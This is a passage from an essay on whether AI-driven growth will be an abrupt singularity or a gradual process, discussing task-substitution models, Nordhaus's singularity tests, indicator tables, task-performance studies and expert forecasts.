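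| Year | Fast tasks' share (elasticity 0.5) | Total growth | Fast tasks' share (elasticity 2) | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.8% | 20% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 36% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 56% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 87% | 35% |

For the same rate of machine improvement, economic growth depends on how well the output of the fast-improving part of the economy can substitute for the output of the slower parts. If it is a poor substitute, the economy grows quickly for a few years and then about as slowly as its slowest part. If it is a good substitute, the fast-improving part comes to dominate the economy.

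The table is based on a fixed list of automated tasks. If machines keep taking over new tasks, they add to the fast-growing part of the economy while falling prices shrink its share. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that these effects can roughly cancel out and leave growth steady, which is one possible explanation for why a century and a half of automation has not made rich countries grow ever faster.

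They also show how growth could explode. If machines did every task, output would depend on capital and technology alone:

Y = A × K

If society invests a fifth of its output and machines never wear out, capital grows at 0.2 × A, where A is output per unit of capital. With A at 0.5, this is 10% a year, and when technology doubles A, it is 20%. The growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves, but output stays finite on every date. In other versions, where machines also do the research, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the hyperbolic curve. A single essential task that machines can't do and nobody can speed up prevents either result.

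The list of essential tasks therefore matters more than how clever the machine is, and critics of fast change can count too many tasks as essential. A task is essential only if people can't do without it or find a way around it. Many tasks that look essential exist because of how firms currently work. Others, such as waiting a year to see whether a drug has side effects, probably are essential if people want the drug to be safe.

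### Nordhaus looks for a singularity in the accounts

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus devises tests based on substitution. He divides the economy into information, which gets cheaper very fast, and everything else. Growth can keep accelerating if information replaces the rest easily enough, either in what people buy or in what firms use in production.

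If consumers were making that substitution, the share of spending on information goods should rise as their prices fall, as in the right half of the table. Nordhaus found no general shift in spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. On the production side, he expected a coming singularity to speed up productivity growth and raise capital's share of income at the expense of wages. The stock of capital should also grow faster and consist more and more of computers and software.

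Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information's share of the capital stock had moved in the direction expected before a singularity, but so slowly that he put any singularity on the order of a century away. In the 2021 version, he still concluded that the singularity is not near.

His data come from before language models were useful to most firms, so they can't settle what happens now. His method has held up better than his conclusion because it requires no agreement about what intelligence is, and statistical offices already publish most of the numbers it needs. But it would give little warning. If machines spread through nearly all tasks but a few human ones remained essential, productivity and income shares might look fairly ordinary until machines took over the last of those tasks, and then change very quickly.

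### Signs of an event and signs of a process

| What to watch | An abrupt event | A long process |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Jumps far above past rates within a few years | Stays near past rates while AI keeps improving |
| Spending on AI and computing | Takes a rising share of income as prices fall | Levels off as a share, like spending on food |
| Time from a new capability to its ordinary use | Falls to months in most industries | Falls in software but hardly elsewhere |
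| Spread across kinds of work | Many tasks go from impossible to routine together | Success rises gradually on nearly all tasks |
| Effect of laws and habits | Places with different rules end up alike | Places with different rules drift apart |

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI's success spreads across kinds of work, using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. It found a "rising tide" of gradual improvement across many tasks, and little sign of "crashing waves", which are sudden jumps on a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, the figure in 2030 will be about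 93%, within the 88–97% range the study projects for most text-based tasks.

This is evidence that machine capabilities are advancing through a process, though a short one. It is weaker evidence about the economy, because the standard was work of minimally sufficient quality, and a firm can't dismiss a lawyer if the replacement's work is adequate only nine times in ten. A smooth rise in capabilities could also still have a sudden effect if the rising sea in Hanson's metaphor reaches its plateau.

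Forecasters do expect AI to have a very large impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture, and 11% to the top level, the rise of humans. Vinge made that last comparison in 1993, so the 11% is the probability experts gave to a change as big as the one he predicted, by a date ten years after his window closes.

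Experts are far more cautious about economic output. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked about growth if AI advances rapidly. Even then, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10% or more a year in 2050. At that rate, an economy doubles in about seven years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far slower than the doubling every few weeks that Hanson's growth modes suggest.

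Anthropic's revenue growth should separate the two views fairly soon. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from the $10 billion range it had reached by early 2026, it would pass $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US output, in about three years. At sixfold a year, which is nearer the current rate that the AI Futures Project assumes, it would take less than a year longer. The group expects growth to slow. If it slows because customers have bought all the AI work they can use without reorganising their firms, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about what sets the pace.
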